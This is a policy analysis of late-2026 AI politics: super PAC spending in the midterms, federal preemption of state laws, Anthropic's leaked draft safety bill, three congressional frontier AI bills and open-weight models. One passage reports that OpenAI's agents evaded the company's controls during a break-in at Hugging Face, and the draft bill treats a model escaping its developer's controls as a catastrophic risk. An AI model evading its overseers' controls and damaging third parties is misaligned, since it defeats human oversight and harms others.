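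These results are weak evidence of what voters think of AI policy. Democrats did well nationally, so a Republican backed by AI money might have lost anyway. Many of the advertisements also avoided AI policy. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Wins are no better as evidence, because both industries backed many candidates in safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October.

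Campaign spending can also affect legislation even when it doesn't win a race, because a legislator who saw what happened to Bores may soften a bill to avoid the same treatment. Leading the Future named Bores as its first target in November 2025, a month before Hochul obtained her changes to the RAISE Act. The timing suggests a connection, but companies and trade associations had been lobbying against the bill since the summer, and Hochul gave her own reasons for the changes.

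The two networks also divided people within the same company. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI employees gave to groups that opposed Leading the Future, and that a staff backlash led Brockman to withdraw a further $25 million donation. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

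### State laws or a national standard

Leading the Future's main demand, federal preemption of state AI laws, had already divided the labs in 2025. That March, OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from those laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. In May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing them as part of a budget bill. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the ban "far too blunt an instrument" in The New York Times. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Many state attorneys general and child safety groups had also opposed the ban, so Anthropic's opposition was hardly decisive.

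OpenAI has since changed its position and now describes its approach as "reverse federalism", in which similar state laws gradually lead to a national standard. Pielemeier and colleagues report that the company wants every state law to require a public safety framework, incident reports and independent audits. States would also lead on child safety, energy and education, and the federal government would handle national security and highly technical reviews.

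Anthropic opposes preemption of state laws unless the federal law at least matches its own proposal, the Advanced AI Framework. Google seems willing to defer to the federal government on national security but hasn't taken an explicit position on preemption. Microsoft's Brad Smith has criticised the current patchwork as regulation without "transparent or complete rules".

In practice, OpenAI and Anthropic differ mostly about timing, since both would eventually accept a single national standard. OpenAI treats state laws as a route to a federal law, while Anthropic treats them as protection until a good federal law exists. OpenAI's stated policy conflicts more sharply with the position of Leading the Future, a campaign its president helped to fund, than with Anthropic's. Leading the Future supported overriding state laws without an equivalent federal standard.

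### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices. The bill was much weaker than many people expected from a company that had called its framework the strongest proposal from any lab or policymaker.

Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above California's thresholds for a catastrophe ($1 billion in damage, or 50 people killed or seriously injured). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. California uses the same thresholds for a different purpose, to decide what a company must assess and disclose.

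The draft would work roughly as follows, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026):

1. Independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine a lab and its models. The lab may pay them as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.
2. An evaluator who finds an imminent risk of a listed kind tells the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.
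3. If the government wants to halt the model, it has to persuade a federal judge, as BagheeraAltered (2026), in *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill*, adds.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how hard it is to meet the standard for stopping a model. OpenAI's agents evaded the company's controls, which would have met one condition, but they did little economic damage and hurt nobody. To stop the model, the government would have had to show that a far worse event was foreseeable and imminent, even though this kind of behaviour had surprised OpenAI.

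Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now and could prevent stronger laws later. This concern deserves attention partly because the government had forced two of Anthropic's own models off the market in June without going to court. Those removals also explain why a company might want a judge involved. A hearing protects developers from arbitrary orders, but it takes time, and the government would carry the burden of proof on a question that science can't yet answer well.

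The draft would also have overridden some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting. This was largely consistent with Anthropic's earlier statement that it would accept preemption by a federal law that matched its own proposal, since a spokesperson said the draft represented that proposal. Anthropic can therefore make this condition more or less strict by changing what it proposes.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put the company's published ideas into legislative language because lawmakers had asked to see them in that form. He said it did not include everything Anthropic wanted in law, and that some ideas, such as those on pacing, were too new. The company also promised to rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

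Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is telling legislators what it will settle for, so a weak text becomes the starting point for negotiation. This seems tactically right. If the most safety-minded lab asks for little, a legislator who asks for more has to explain why even that lab didn't ask for it.

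### Three bills in Congress

Congress had moved slowly. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). But by 4 December there were three serious proposals on frontier AI, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

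| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sponsors** | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| **Who tests** | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| **Main control** | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Approval before any advanced model is released | Federal safety standards, with tests before internal as well as public use |
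| **Effect on stronger state laws** | None | None | None |

The last row is a change from the original FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July with Trahan as a co-sponsor. That bill would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version. The labs' disagreement may have made preemption harder to defend, but so did the summer's incidents and an election in which voters rejected data centres almost everywhere.

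Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act covers agents most fully. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Today Hugging Face would normally have to prove that OpenAI had been careless before it could recover its losses. Liability for the unintended action itself could make recovery much easier, though much depends on the final wording. Hashim and colleagues describe no such liability in the other two bills. The July version of FRONTIER required companies to report serious incidents, which would inform the government but not compensate the victim. MONITOR's approval requirement applies before release, so it would not by itself cover an agent that a lab uses only internally.

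SAFE would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve and require meaningful human oversight of AI research. In effect, CAISI could forbid fully automated AI research. But the bill is still a discussion draft, and most of it would take effect only after 18 months.

Two of the three texts are only days old, so the companies' earlier statements are the best guide to their likely positions. Meta rejects any review before release and would presumably oppose all three. Google's plan for an industry-funded certifier is closer to independent testing than to placing government evaluators on the company's premises. SAFE is closer to Anthropic's public statements than Anthropic's own leaked draft was. OpenAI's position is too unclear to predict. These are inferences, and a company that supports a bill's principle can still oppose its details.

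Maloy, the only Republican behind SAFE, received about $1 million in support from Public First's Republican arm. That does not prove the money bought the bill. Leading the Future spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, and PACs often choose candidates who already agree with them or who are going to win anyway.

### A different coalition for open weights

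The companies' alliances vary by issue. In July 2026, Google joined a statement supporting open-weight models. That same summer, it was discussing a shared standards body with Anthropic and OpenAI, whose best models are closed.

Google can consistently support both efforts, since it sells closed models and also publishes open ones. But the efforts conflict over testing before release. A regulator can order a lab to switch off a closed model, but a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, so a rule that relies on blocking an open model can only work before release. Strict pre-release tests therefore burden open models more, and supporters of open weights have reason to resist them even if they accept audits and incident reports. Their opponents can reply that open models most need testing before release because nobody can recall them.

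The White House's access framework, finished in August, appears to leave out open-weight models. The statement came a few weeks earlier, so it could have influenced the framework. However, officials had been working on the framework since June, and they had a practical reason to leave those models out, because a federal review would do nothing about the Chinese open models that anyone can already download.

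### Whether division changed the outcome

Four legislative fights over frontier AI had ended by December 2026:

| Measure | How the companies lined up | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **SB 1047** | Divided | Weakened, passed, then vetoed |
| **Ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws** | Divided | Removed by the Senate |
| **SB 53** | Anthropic in favour; OpenAI preferred federal rules | Weakened, then became law |
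| **RAISE Act** | Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the final text; investors opposed the bill | Weakened, then became law |

The two measures that divided the labs most sharply failed, and the two on which they were closer to agreement passed. All three state bills were weakened along the way. Four cases are too few to show that division among the companies makes a measure fail. If each measure had an even chance of passing whatever the companies did, a two-two split would be the most likely result, and there would still be a one-in-eight chance of all four passing or all four failing.

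The cases also differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the companies' division. The ban on state laws would have removed regulation, so companies that wanted less regulation lost when it failed but won when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. SB 53, unlike SB 1047, followed an expert report that Newsom had commissioned. Companies also choose sides after they have read a bill. A strict bill is more likely both to divide them and to be vetoed, so the division may have resulted from the same strictness that led to the veto.

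There is no good comparison group for judging the effect of these splits, because the labs have never united for or against a binding frontier AI law that then came to a vote. A bill they all opposed might never find a sponsor, and so would go uncounted. The closest they have come to uniting is on the White House accord, which is not binding. The executive order on a supervised standards body stalled after Meta and Nvidia opposed the idea. Both outcomes are consistent with one determined opponent being able to block a strong rule, but SB 53 became law despite objections from much of the industry.

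Disagreement among the companies may matter more for the arguments it gives legislators. Wiener could answer the claim that SB 53 was unworkable by pointing to a frontier lab that had endorsed it. In 2024 he had won more cautious support from Anthropic for SB 1047 by accepting many of the company's amendments, but Newsom vetoed the bill.
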